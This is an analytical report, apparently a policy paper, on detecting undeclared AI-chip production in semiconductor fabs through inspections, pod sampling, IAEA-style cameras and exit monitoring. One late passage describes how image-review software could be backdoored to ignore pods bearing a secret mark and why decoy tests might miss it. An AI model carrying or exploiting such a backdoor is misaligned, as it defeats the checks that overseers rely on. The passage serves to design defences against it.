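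Pod traffic is just as hard to interpret. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Modeling vehicle-free transport to enable elimination of bottlenecks*, the transport system in a 300 mm fab must handle between 1,000 and 10,000 pod movements an hour, and a single bay can need more than 1,000. An inspector standing in that bay would see a movement every three or four seconds. If an undeclared run made up 1% of production, about ten of the bay's thousand movements each hour would belong to it.

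Those ten would look like all the others, because the software's instructions to the vehicles do not depend on who will buy the chips. Unusual routes are not suspicious in themselves. In the simulated fab, for example, the software sends poor-quality wafers for repair before their next regular step.

### Pods, screens and wafer markings

Some pods have a clear panel through which an inspector can see the edges of the wafers, stacked 10 mm apart. The inspector can count the wafers but can't see any pattern on them. A tag reader gives the pod's identifier, and a screen at a tool or stocker may show the lot, the product and the next step, usually in codes that somebody from the fab has to explain.

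Each wafer is also marked with its own number. The marks can be as small as 1 mm by 3 mm, to leave more room for circuits, according to Vision Systems Design's *Vision system tracks wafer processes*. Inspectors would normally read them using a sorter, a machine that opens pods and moves wafers between slots or from one pod to another. Fortrend, which makes sorters, says built-in readers can check each number against the fab's manufacturing execution system.

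The pod's tag, the lot name on the screen and the number on the wafer all lead to entries in the same software. If the fab has recorded a lot of AI accelerators as phone processors, an inspector who compares the three will find no discrepancy. The wafer numbers are more useful for finding a wafer that is missing from the fab's list, or two wafers with the same number.

### What can the eye tell from a patterned wafer?

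While a sorter has a pod open, an inspector at its window can look at the wafers themselves. A patterned wafer shows a grid of shiny rectangles, one for each die, and their size is a real clue to the product. The chip-design site AnySilicon gives a common formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, it is approximately:

π(*d*/2)² / *S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

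The number of dies on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's, less an allowance for incomplete dies around the edge. A lithography machine can print only a little over 800 square millimetres in one exposure, and many AI processors come close to that limit. A die of 800 square millimetres gives about 65 per wafer, while one of 100 square millimetres, the size of a small phone processor, gives about 640. An inspector could tell the two apart by counting only the dies across the middle of the wafer, where roughly 10 of the large ones fit, compared with 30 of the small ones.

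Journalists have made this sort of estimate from photographs. Cutress (2018), in *Spotted*, counted about 36 dies from top to bottom and 22 from side to side on a wafer of Qualcomm laptop processors at a trade event. That gave a die of 8.3 by 13.5 mm, or 112 square millimetres, which he treated as an upper limit.

Die-size estimates are less accurate when the observer can't count the dies on a whole wafer. In SemiAccurate's *How big is Qualcomm’s Snapdragon X Elite SoC?* (2023), a reporter looking through a block of glass estimated a later Qualcomm die at 182 square millimetres. A leaked image reported in Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm Snapdragon X die shot reveals massive CPU cores with huge caches* put it at 169.6, so the first estimate was about 7% too high. An error of that size would not stop an inspector from telling a phone chip from a very large AI processor. Notebookcheck lists three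 recent phone processors at about 126 to 140 square millimetres.

It would matter when the choice is between two large chips. WikiChip's list of large dies includes Nvidia's GA100, an AI processor of 826 square millimetres, and its TU102, a graphics chip of 754 square millimetres that Nvidia sold for gaming. The formula gives 62 GA100s per wafer and 69 TU102s. A careful count could separate the two, but the inspector would need to know both sizes already to tell which one was for AI. Some processors for servers and network equipment are also very large.

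AI chips can also be small. AMD builds its MI300 accelerators from several smaller dies, called chiplets, and the ones that do most of the computing are about the size of a phone processor. A company that wanted to hide AI chips among phone chips could choose a design like this.

The clue is also weakest early in production. A wafer has no grid until lithography patterns its first layer, and the grid may be faint for some time afterwards. A single exposure can cover 26 by 33 mm, enough for six of the 134-square-millimetre phone dies that Notebookcheck measured. An inspector who could see only the edges of each exposure might mistake six phone dies for one very large AI die.

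An inspector can learn little about a chip by eye beyond its size. The eye can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre apart, which is several thousand times the width of the finest lines on an advanced chip. Large repeated blocks might be visible under a magnifier, but gaming chips have those too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes inferring a chip's performance from its design or from a finished chip that specialists have taken apart, but an inspector beside the production line has neither.

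### Drawing pods at random

If inspectors cannot spot hidden wafers by walking around, they could open pods at random. For example, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month with a three-month cycle time has 150,000 wafers in progress, which fill 6,000 pods. If 500 of the wafers it starts each month are undeclared, the building holds 1,500 undeclared wafers at any time, filling 60 pods, or 1% of the total. At 65 large dies per wafer, the undeclared wafers would yield 32,500 AI processors a month, minus any defective ones.

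Each hidden wafer stays in the fab for about three months, so a single visit has a chance of finding any started in the previous quarter.

If 1% of pods are hidden, 20 random draws have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is 50% with 69 draws, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives 50% as the IAEA's target probability for detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year.

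Drawing a hidden pod achieves nothing, however, unless the inspector can tell its contents from declared work. If *r* is the chance that an inspector recognises a hidden pod after opening it, the chance of finding the run with *n* draws is:

1 − (1 − 0.01*r*)^*n*

Time also limits what a visit can achieve. Yaskawa's *Factory Automation Accessories* advertises a sorter that handles 300 wafers an hour, or 25 in five minutes. Fortrend's *Lamina Series 200mm Sorter*, a machine for smaller wafers with an optional 300 mm version, handles more than 550 an hour without reading their marks and more than 250 when it aligns and reads each one. A reasonable guess for one sorter is ten minutes a pod, including delivery and a look at the wafers, if the next pod is already waiting.

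| Pods opened | Chance that at least one is hidden | Chance of finding the run if *r* is 50% | Chance of finding the run if *r* is 10% | Time with one sorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 2% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% | 50 hours |

Inspectors could open around 40 pods in a working day with about seven hours on the floor. Even if they recognised every hidden pod they opened, they would have a 33% chance of finding the run. Using more sorters would help, but the fab needs its sorters for production.

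These figures depend on a fair draw. A pod left off the fab's list can't be drawn from it, so inspectors should choose locations instead, such as a particular stocker shelf or load port, or the next vehicle to pass a pillar. They should also read the mark on every wafer in the pod. A fab might put one hidden wafer in each of 1,500 otherwise ordinary pods, where a quick look at the top wafer would usually miss it. If inspectors read every mark, spreading the wafers out this way would make them easier to find, because a quarter of the pods would contain one and 20 draws would almost certainly include such a pod.

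A more dangerous trick would be to give each hidden pod the same lot name and wafer numbers as a declared one. Any hidden pod the inspectors drew would then match the list. They would notice the duplication only if they drew both copies of a pod, and the chance of that in 100 draws from the 6,000 pods is less than 2%.

Boyer and colleagues suggest a remedy in a proposal for enrichment plants. The operator would log each uranium cylinder's number, its station, and the times it is connected and disconnected on a tamper-resistant computer, almost as they happen. Inspectors would arrive at random times and check the plant against the log. If a fab had to log every pod's location this way, it could list only one location for each identity. One of the two copies would therefore always be away from its listed location, and the chance of drawing a suspicious pod would return to 1% per draw.

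Honest mistakes would make hidden pods harder to identify. If 5% of ordinary pods had a discrepancy, because of a misread tag or an unrecorded repair, 100 draws would turn up on average about five innocent discrepancies and one hidden pod. Inspectors would have to investigate all six, and the fab could cite the five genuine mistakes to argue that the hidden pod was a mistake too.

### Reasons to expect little from a visit

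Enrichment plants are the closest precedent for detecting extra wafers, and they support the sceptics. Boyer and colleagues found that the IAEA was visiting some plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium, the plants' normal product. The visits could reveal highly enriched uranium because it is a different material. Extra low-enriched uranium is the same material as the declared product, just as an extra AI wafer may be identical to a declared one. More visits of the same kind would not have solved the problem, so Boyer and colleagues proposed the new records as well as random timing.

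A determined cheat may also stage what inspectors see. In a case brought in 2026, prosecutors allege that three men conspired to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they staged thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer. Before a U.S. Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. No court has yet tested these accusations.

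*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check that equipment works, examine stickers for tampering and verify the identities of company representatives. In one case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper also notes that inspectors need a record of which chips should be present to confirm that the right ones are there.

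A fab is harder to stage than a warehouse because a working EUV machine is hard to fake. But a cheat could run real wafers through real tools and falsify only the labels. Checking that the equipment works would not reveal this, though checking the tool plates for signs of tampering could.

Inspectors also miss things that are in plain sight. *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 15 staff members at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compared two lists on a screen while the screen's background changed colour up to four times. They had been told to watch for the changes, but on average they noticed only 40% to 60% of them. About half of the group saw most of the changes, and the rest saw few or none. When both lists were in nearly the same order,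 people worked faster but missed more numbers with two digits swapped.

In another of their experiments, 60 staff members followed a guide through a two-storey industrial building. Those who carried a map pointed more accurately towards the landmarks their guide had shown them than those without one, but they took longer to recognise other objects they had passed. An inspector checking tools against a list may therefore be less likely to notice a new door in one of the bays. One inspector could carry the list while another looked around.

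Neither experiment took place in a fab, and the participants were not trained inspectors. A screen that changes colour is also a poor stand-in for a new machine the size of a van. The results are better evidence that attention is limited than of how much a fab inspector would miss.

Comparing visits made months apart is even harder. Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* describes tests in which people recorded boards covered with pictures of industrial parts, then looked for changes two days or six months later. Notes that combined writing and drawing worked better than notes with only one. People with cameras detected changes more accurately but worked more slowly. They also often lost track of where an object had been, and were confident even when wrong. Inspectors using photo albums should therefore write the position and direction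 of view beside each picture.

### What presence adds

Being able to question staff is probably the greatest advantage of having a person on the floor over relying on the fab's own data. A fab can prepare consistent records in advance, but preparing every employee for an inspector's unplanned questions is much harder.

Inspectors would have to put different questions to different staff. The technicians who maintain the machines could explain when a tool arrived, how heavily the fab uses it and why it stopped last night. Their answers would help expose undeclared tools. But the technicians may know nothing about the wafers inside, so questions about a particular wafer lot should go to production planners, shift managers and the people who look after the masks.

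An inspector could point to a pod on a shelf and ask what it is waiting for, then separately ask the planner and the shift manager where it will go next. If they agree, the inspector could wait to see whether the pod goes there. Honest staff will sometimes disagree, since nobody can know the status of all 6,000 pods, but in an honest fab someone should be able to find out why their answers differ.

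Inspections also make a hidden run harder to keep secret because more people have to know about it. Without inspections, only a few planners and mask specialists might need to know. If inspectors can open any pod, the people who operate the sorters, escort visitors and answer questions on each shift may also have to know what to avoid. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of revealing the run during an inspection, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it is 40% with ten people and 79% with thirty.

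The 5% is only an illustration, and a government could reduce it for everyone involved at once by threatening them all. Fab staff might not dare to speak in front of an escort, so interviews should be private and include enough uninvolved people that nobody can identify a source from the list of interviewees. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might stop employees from contacting a verification body, and they mention regular in-person interviews as a possible solution. An inspector's visit may be some employees' only chance to report what they know.

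Letting inspectors choose which pods to open matters even when nobody talks. A fab that knew which 40 pods they would open could make sure all of them were ordinary. If inspectors choose on the spot, the fab needs a convincing explanation ready for all 60 hidden pods, wherever they are, throughout the visit. This is a real burden, but it would not stop a well-organised cheat whose false labels already matched the records.

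### The chance per visit

The chance per visit is the probability that inspectors notice an undeclared run if they visit while it is under way. The table gives rough estimates for the same 6,000-pod fab, assuming it has 1,200 tools. The estimates assume that four inspectors spend seven hours on the floor, with two checking tools against the list and the other two opening 40 pods. They also assume that the fab fixed its list of pods and their locations before the visit, and that nobody reveals the run.

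| What the fab is hiding | Chance from walking the floor | Chance with 40 opened pods |
|---|---|---|
| An EUV machine in an open hall | Above 95% | No change |
| One small tool | About 55% | No change |
| A room missing from the plan | Low on a routine visit | No change |
| 500 extra wafers a month, missing from the list | Close to zero | Up to 33% |
| 500 very large AI wafers a month, labelled as phone chips | Close to zero | Up to 33%, less for early-stage wafers |
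| 500 AI wafers a month, labelled as another chip with dies of similar size | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The high figure for an EUV machine assumes that the inspectors start with the lithography halls, where the machines are few and very large. For a small tool, two inspectors would get through about 70% of the list in seven hours. The estimate also assumes that they notice 80% of the discrepancies they pass. This is based on Jesse Adamczyk, a Sandia engineer, who told R&D World that manual visual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective. He was talking about searching small parts for defects, so the figure is only a rough guide to searching a hall for machines.

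Inspectors would look for undeclared rooms in separate surveys of walls and pipes. On a routine visit, they might still notice a pod track that runs through a wall, or staff coming through a door that is not on the plan.

Detecting extra wafers depends almost entirely on the list. If the fab can add entries after the inspectors arrive, it can give each hidden pod a declared identity as soon as the inspectors choose it, and the 33% falls towards zero. The same happens if the fab reported a false total from the beginning and included the hidden lots in its list, unless someone adds up the list and compares it with the reported production.

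A cheat who expects inspectors to open pods does best to label the wafers falsely as a product with dies of about the same size. Inspectors could expose the false label only by comparing the wafer with the declared masks or sending it to a laboratory. An agreement could remove part of the incentive by limiting all dies above a certain size, whatever their declared purpose. Labelling an AI processor as a gaming chip would then gain nothing. However, the makers of gaming chips would object, and AI accelerators built from small chiplets would escape the limit.

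## Could cameras do the watching?

Inspectors who spend seven hours in a fab learn little about what happens there on other days. Cameras could record what happens between visits, as they already do at nuclear sites. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That total has barely changed in a decade. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* (2016) put it at just over 1,400, and the IAEA counted 1,376 in 2023.

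Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend continuous monitoring as the first layer of an AI treaty, with on-site inspections to follow up anomalies. Their proposed network would use sources such as power-grid and chip-export data, and they do not discuss cameras inside fabs.

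### How the IAEA's cameras work

An IAEA camera has a housing that shows whether anyone has tampered with it and records the details. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* says this allows both the agency and the inspected state to trust the images. A protected core holds the image sensor and the secret keys. The camera encrypts its images so outsiders can't view them, and authenticates them so a reviewer can tell if anyone has altered one. Long-lasting batteries keep it running without outside power.

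The cameras take still pictures instead of video, which saves battery power and makes review easier. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. An enrichment plant needs frequent pictures, but a storage site needs fewer because moving heavy material there takes a crane, which would probably still be in view in the next picture. Software then picks out movement, and inspectors compare it with the operator's reports.

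Some sites send their data straight to the IAEA, while at others inspectors collect it when they visit. Remote transmission saves work and gives early warning of a failing camera, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency also says its monitoring equipment preserved an unbroken record at sites that inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

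The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment were more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from the number of failures per use, so the figure does not mean that each camera worked 99.9% of the time. But if each of 300 cameras in a fab failed for 0.1% of the time, together they would lose about seven hours of coverage a day. Important positions would therefore need two cameras with overlapping views.

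Governments can interrupt coverage for much longer than equipment faults do. The Media Line's *Iran's Nuclear Agency Shuts Down 2 IAEA Surveillance Cameras* reports that Iran switched off the cameras watching an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, while more than 80% of the IAEA's cameras kept running. Iran had also been withholding recordings since February 2021 and said it would hand them over if the 2015 nuclear deal was restored, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA was asking for help with Iran again in September 2026.

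A fab agreement should therefore require the cameras to send encrypted copies of their images abroad almost immediately. It should also specify what happens when a camera stops working. For example, a tool might have to stop if nobody restored its camera within an hour. Inspectors would know when the outage began and which pods might have moved unseen, though an outage alone would not prove that the fab was cheating.

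### Where would the cameras go?

In a nuclear store, movement is rare enough that someone can review each instance. A single bay in a fab can have a thousand pod movements an hour, so software that flagged all movement would flag nearly every picture. Fab cameras would therefore need to identify individual pods. The treaty body could issue a large printed code for each pod, and software could compare each sighting with the fab's log. This would work only if the fab could not change the log afterwards, as with the tamper-resistant records that Boyer and colleagues proposed for enrichment plants.

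| Position | What cameras would count | What they would miss | What the footage could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography load ports | Pods arriving, and how long they stay | The masks in use and the design on the wafers | Each machine's output and downtime |
| Stockers | Pods going in and out | The wafers in each pod | Bottlenecks, and which orders get priority |
| Links between buildings | Pods crossing in each direction | Carriers that people take by another route | How the owner divides work between fabs |
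| Wafer intake | Boxes of blank wafers | Test wafers that the fab later turns into products | Suppliers and monthly wafer starts |
| Exits | Boxes, crates and vehicles | Wafers hidden in waste, equipment or clothing | Customers, shipment sizes and coming product launches |

Cameras would be most useful at the lithography load ports, because every wafer has to return there many times. A lithography machine usually shares its load ports with the machine that coats and develops the wafers, so the camera would point at those shared ports. The fab in the earlier example starts 50,000 wafers a month, 500 of them undeclared. If each wafer needs 30 EUV exposures and every pod is full, pods would make about 2,000 visits a day to the EUV machines. The hidden wafers would account for 20 of those visits.

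The daily total would not reveal them. When an exposure goes wrong, a fab can strip off the resist and repeat the exposure. Repeating 2% of exposures would add 40 visits a day, twice as many as the hidden run. Checking each pod against the log is far more effective, because a pod missing from the log would trigger an alarm at each of its roughly 30 lithography visits, starting with the first.

Cameras would also help detect a hidden pod that carries the same identity as a declared one. Inspectors drawing 100 pods at random had less than a 2% chance of picking both copies. Cameras would sometimes record the same code in two places at once, or at two machines within too short a time for one pod to have travelled between them. A cheat would have to coordinate both pods' movements for three months to avoid this.

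A camera can't show what is inside a closed pod, so a fab could hide undeclared wafers in the empty slots of a declared one. The fab could also log AI accelerators as phone processors, and cameras would reveal no discrepancy. Cameras would help detect false product labels only if they led inspectors to open a pod.

Cameras at a stocker could track how many pods are inside by counting those that enter and leave, but small errors would add up. If 2,000 pods a day went in or out and the software missed one in a thousand, the total could drift by up to two pods a day. After a month it could be off by 60, which is as many pods as the hidden run has in the whole fab. Inspectors would need to correct the total regularly, for instance by having the crane visit every shelf while a camera read the codes.

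On a bridge between buildings, a vehicle travelling at 3 metres a second would cross a 6-metre field of view in two seconds. A camera there would have to take a picture at least every second, the shortest interval the IAEA uses. If the owner had agreed to close the bridge, a laser curtain might be enough. It could show that something had crossed without recording an image of it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states to detect anything entering a storage area. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists non-optical surveillance among the capabilities the agency wants for future systems.

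Counting blank wafers at the intake has a different weakness, because the count doesn't show how the fab uses them. Fabs use many wafers to test their tools, and they clean and reuse some of them. If a fab bought 5,000 wafers a month and declared them all as test wafers, it could supply the whole hidden run by secretly using a tenth of them for products, and the intake count would still be correct.

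Cameras would be better at finding undeclared tools. A large machine takes weeks to install, so even one picture an hour should reveal it. Smaller tools might be hidden behind others, but inspectors could scan the hall with a laser during visits. The IAEA already uses three-dimensional scans to find changes in a room since the last scan and to check its layout against the site's declared plans.

### Fitting cameras into a working fab

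Ordinary cameras contain plastics and glues that give off vapours, and some have fans that could blow out particles. Fab cameras would need sealed metal housings without fans, cables made from fab-approved materials, and a vapour test before installation. Heat would not be a serious problem, since 300 cameras at 10 watts each would give off only 3 kilowatts across the building.

In lithography areas, the cameras must not emit blue or ultraviolet light. They would have to work under the yellow lamps there, so the codes on the pods should be black and white. Using infrared lamps instead could interfere with the infrared signals that overhead vehicles commonly use to communicate with load ports.

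Builders have attached bridges to fabs without stopping production, so installing cameras should not require a shutdown. Clamping them in place would avoid the dust from drilling, and a single cable could carry power and data. The cameras would have to stay clear of the overhead vehicles and block as little of the downward airflow as possible. Technicians could install most of them during scheduled maintenance on the nearest tool or section of track. Installing 300 cameras at six a day would take 50 days.

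Using a fab's existing cameras would be quicker and cheaper than installing new ones, but a fab that controls the cameras can delay the video or replace it with an old recording. Sharing new cameras with the inspectors is a better option. At nuclear sites, the IAEA already shares cameras with national and regional authorities, which supply some of them. In a fab, each camera could authenticate its images as it took them and send identical copies to both sides.

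Authentication proves that an image came from a particular camera and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the scene was real. Someone could put a screen in front of the lens. Overlapping cameras would make this harder, and so would a small yellow light flashing in view of the lens in an unpredictable pattern set by the treaty body.

### Who would watch 7,200 hours a day?

Three hundred cameras running continuously would produce 7,200 hours of video a day. At 5 megabits a second, each camera would record 54 gigabytes a day, and all 300 would record about 16 terabytes. Watching all the video would take 900 people working eight-hour shifts at normal speed, or 45 people even at 20 times normal speed.

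Still pictures would take up about a twentieth as much data as the video. If each camera took one every ten seconds, the fab would produce 2.6 million pictures a day, which would fill about 0.8 terabytes at 300 kilobytes each. A few cameras on bridges would need shorter intervals. People couldn't look through 2.6 million pictures a day, so software would have to do most of the review.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software, which is trained on many examples instead of given fixed rules, to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada. It had also validated the software for one facility in Japan. The IAEA reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review, but it gives no figure for the hours saved or the error rate. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* also says that AI is making it more efficient to review surveillance footage.

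These results show that a safeguards agency can rely on such software in routine work. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a fab, where the scene is much busier and the pods look alike. But reading a printed code is easier than recognising an unfamiliar object, and the fab's log would provide the expected code.

False alarms would determine how many staff the system needed. Suppose the cameras recorded 100,000 pod sightings a day. If the software misread one in a thousand, checking the 100 false alarms at five minutes each would take one reviewer a little over eight hours. If it misread one in a hundred, the work would take about ten people. Reviewers could save time by waiting for a second sighting, because a pod that was really missing from the log would keep setting off alarms, while most misreadings would not recur. A scratched code could still cause repeated errors until the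 fab replaced it.

### How could both sides trust the software?

The inspected state would worry that the software sent out more than it should, and the treaty body would worry that the fab had trained it to ignore certain pods. Both sides could examine the source code and training images, build the program together and record its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The program would then run on a sealed computer in the fab. Like the devices an inspector carries, this computer would be chosen at random from several identical ones. The program's messages could follow a fixed format with room only for a count, a place, a time and a type of anomaly.

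The source code alone would not show whether a deep-learning program can be trusted, because the program's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. Someone could train it to ignore any pod with a particular small mark on its lid. As a safeguard, each side could train its own program and both could run on the same images, with an alarm whenever either finds a discrepancy. The fab could not then hide a pod by corrupting only one program, although reviewers would have more false alarms to check.

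Inspectors could also test the system by having the fab move decoy pods that are missing from the log, at times and places the inspectors choose. A program that misses at least 5% of such pods would have at most a 0.95^59, or about 5%, chance of catching every decoy in 59 independent tests. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the system catches ordinary unlisted pods. It would be much weaker evidence that the system catches pods with a hidden mark known only to the cheat, because the decoys might not carry that mark.

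Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that an AI system that both sides trust could check complex claims without revealing the secrets behind them, but they thought this depended on favourable advances in the technology. Matching pod codes to a log is far simpler. The harder part is agreeing on who controls the cameras, the computer and the log.

### What the footage would give away

TSMC has already published video of pods moving around its Arizona fab, but a timed record of every pod would be much more sensitive. Anyone who followed one pod for three months could work out the order in which its wafers went through the tools, and much about how long they spent at each. Shipment counts could reveal a customer's next product or move a chipmaker's share price.

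The cameras could film only the load ports, with any visible control panels covered. The software could delete its record of a pod's movements a day or two after matching them to the log, and report only a daily total of mismatches, not production figures. Inspectors would still learn something from the mismatches, but they could no longer reconstruct a process from routine reports.

Deleting the original pictures as well would make it impossible to investigate a suspicion that arose months later. The fab's computer and the treaty body could instead each keep an encrypted copy for six months. They could split the key among the fab's government, the treaty body and a neutral state, so that any two could unlock a chosen clip. The treaty body then couldn't browse the footage alone, and the fab's government couldn't block access alone, the way Iran did. This requires a neutral state that both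 sides trust, which may be hard to find for an agreement between the United States and China.

### Could someone inspect by video call?

When an alarm sounds at night, a remote guided visit could be quicker than sending an inspector. An employee would carry a camera to the place while an inspector elsewhere gave directions. Within perhaps half an hour, the inspector could follow the pod to a sorter and watch a machine open it. Specialists could also help at several fabs in a day without travelling or gowning.

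During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA used remote interactive evaluations, including live video, to look at some drug factories it could not easily visit. Factories could decline, and the sessions did not legally count as inspections. The IAEA chartered aircraft for the first time in 2020 so that its inspectors could keep visiting nuclear sites in person, although it already had well over a thousand cameras in place. Both cases suggest that video helps inspectors see a site but is a poor replacement for the right to enter it.

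The weakness of a video call is that the host's employee controls the view. The employee could walk slowly, avoid a doorway or blame a bad connection while someone moved a pod. They might even film a different room. Fixed cameras would make these tricks harder if the inspector could see the employee appear on them at the expected moment. The inspector should also choose the route during the call and be able to send someone in person if the connection failed. A video call would work best for following up an alarm from cameras the fab does not control, and less well as a routine search.

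### What if inspectors watched only the exits?

Monitoring the exits would avoid most of the problems with contamination and process secrets. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every lorry that left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the arrangement lasted 13 years and that Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were looking for the banned SS-20, a missile about 16 m long, so they could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one.

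Almost any vehicle could carry a wafer. A 300 mm wafer is less than a millimetre thick and weighs about 128 grams, so a month's hidden run of 500 would weigh 64 kg and fit in 20 shipping boxes. Even one wafer could matter. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors only in monitored facilities. A wafer with 65 large dies, each about as powerful as an H100, would have twice that much computing power even if half the dies were faulty.

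Exit monitoring would still catch hidden wafers that left in ordinary shipments. Each wafer weighs 128 grams, so inspectors who know the weight of an empty box can count the wafers inside by weighing it. If the fab declared 1,980 boxes a month and shipped 2,000, inspectors would notice the extra 20. But a cheat could hide wafers in waste containers or in a tool sent out for repair, so inspectors would need the right to x-ray or open anything large enough to hold a wafer, including bags. A cheat could also cut the wafers into dies of about 1.4 grams each, which would be even harder to find, so inspectors should watch for wafer-cutting equipment inside the fab.

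False labels posed a similar problem at Votkinsk. The factory also assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside, and inspectors could use x-rays to tell the missiles apart. An x-ray used to count the wafers in a box would not normally show whether they held AI accelerators or gaming chips, so inspectors would have to open some of the boxes.

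Exits are a good place to do that. Finished wafers have their complete pattern, so a cleared specialist could compare them with a declared design or test them electrically. If inspectors opened 100 of the fab's 2,000 boxes each month, about three a day, they would have a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 hidden ones. If they recognised half the hidden boxes they opened, their chance of finding the run would be 40% in one month and 78% over three. Opening a box would require a sorter in a small clean enclosure at the loading dock, but nobody would have to enter the main cleanroom.

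Another factory must package a hidden wafer's chips before they can be used, which limits the harm from the delay before the wafer reaches the exit. A greater danger is that the fab keeps finished wafers inside. At 500 wafers a month, six months of hidden production would fill only 120 pods, which could be kept in a stocker until the state expelled the inspectors and shipped all the wafers at once. Exit monitoring would therefore need to include regular counts of finished wafers inside the fab, with inspectors opening some of the pods.

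## Who has the skills to inspect a fab?

Opening a pod achieves little unless someone present can tell whether its wafers match the declaration. In the earlier example, 1% of a fab's pods were hidden and inspectors opened 40 pods. A team that recognised half the hidden pods it opened would have an 18% chance of finding the run. A team that recognised one in ten would have a 4% chance, and would have to open 200 pods to reach 18%. Expertise can therefore help more than extra hours on the floor, but most people with it work for chipmakers or their suppliers.

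### What a team needs to know

Nobody understands every machine in a fab. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles Edison Alameda, who supports customers' EUV machines in Arizona. He specialises in positioning, the parts that hold and move the wafer and mask, and colleagues cover the rest of the machine. A small inspection team can't match that depth across 1,200 tools, so it needs people who know what to ask and which records would contain the answer.

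| Skill | Question it answers | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Process integration | Does this sequence of steps fit the declared product? | Spotting a false label in a lot's records |
| Lithography and other tools | What can this machine do, and what has it been doing? | Estimating capacity and reading machine logs |
| Factory automation | Where could a lot be hidden? | Drawing pods fairly |
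| Facilities engineering | What do these pipes, pumps and cables serve? | Finding undeclared rooms |
| Inspection craft | Do people's accounts agree, and will the evidence convince others? | Interviews and proof |
| Chip design | Is this the declared design? | Checking masks and finished wafers |

Process integration engineers work out the order of a product's steps. From a lot's history, they could tell whether it has had too many exposures or wiring layers to be a phone processor. If an AI accelerator and a phone chip go through identical steps, the engineers would have to look for settings that depend on the design. For example, many machines that search wafers for defects compare each die with its neighbours, so their settings must contain the true die size however the fab has labelled the lot. Inspectors should read these settings on the machine itself, because the fab could doctor a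 copy.

The lithography engineer's first job is to judge capacity. ASML's annual report for 2025 gives its NXE:3800E machine a speed of 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the NXE:3600D. An inspector who mistook an NXE:3800E for an NXE:3600D would underestimate its capacity by 27%. Inspectors also can't rely on the model plate alone, because ASML upgraded some NXE:3800E machines to full speed after customers had installed them. The machines also record detailed data that inspectors can compare with the fab's production records.

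An automation engineer would look for lots hidden in the software as well as in the building. Texas Instruments (2025), which mainly makes older types of chip, explains that it separates faulty material electronically first, and physically only when appropriate. A pod on hold may therefore sit among ordinary ones. A cheat could record undeclared lots as held or scrapped while they continued through production, but an automation engineer would know to search for lots that tools were still processing after they had been recorded as scrapped. Without this engineer, the team would depend on the fab's staff for the list of pods it samples from.

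Inspection skills are easy to undervalue because they aren't technical. An engineer who finds an oddity will naturally discuss it with the host's engineers, which gives them time to agree on an explanation. A trained inspector would first question the witnesses separately, secure the records and have both sides seal the pod. Other governments may have to decide whether to accuse a state based on that evidence.

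The chip designer can work elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if an agreement requires special features in each chip, inspectors may need to examine chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. The designer could also do the mask checks described earlier.

A reasonable team would be six people at the fab, with a chip designer on call. The lithography and facilities engineers would check tools, and the automation engineer and an evidence specialist would choose and open pods. The process integration engineer would read lot histories in an office, and the team leader would conduct interviews. Four people would therefore be on the floor, as in the earlier estimates of the chance per visit. Baker suggests combining different types of inspection in one visit, as the US-Russian New START treaty did, so the same six could cover tools, masks and pods. If the team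 had to be smaller, the facilities engineer could skip most visits, because walls and pipes change slowly.

### Outsiders who already work in fabs

Fabs regularly admit outside experts. Toolmakers' service engineers have the deepest access, since they work inside machines that other visitors see only from the aisle. ASML provides support around the clock, with engineers on site and specialists who study a machine's data remotely. Each shift passes on a report on the previous 12 hours. But the customer controls access to the machine, and Alameda asks for extra time on it only when he can justify the need.

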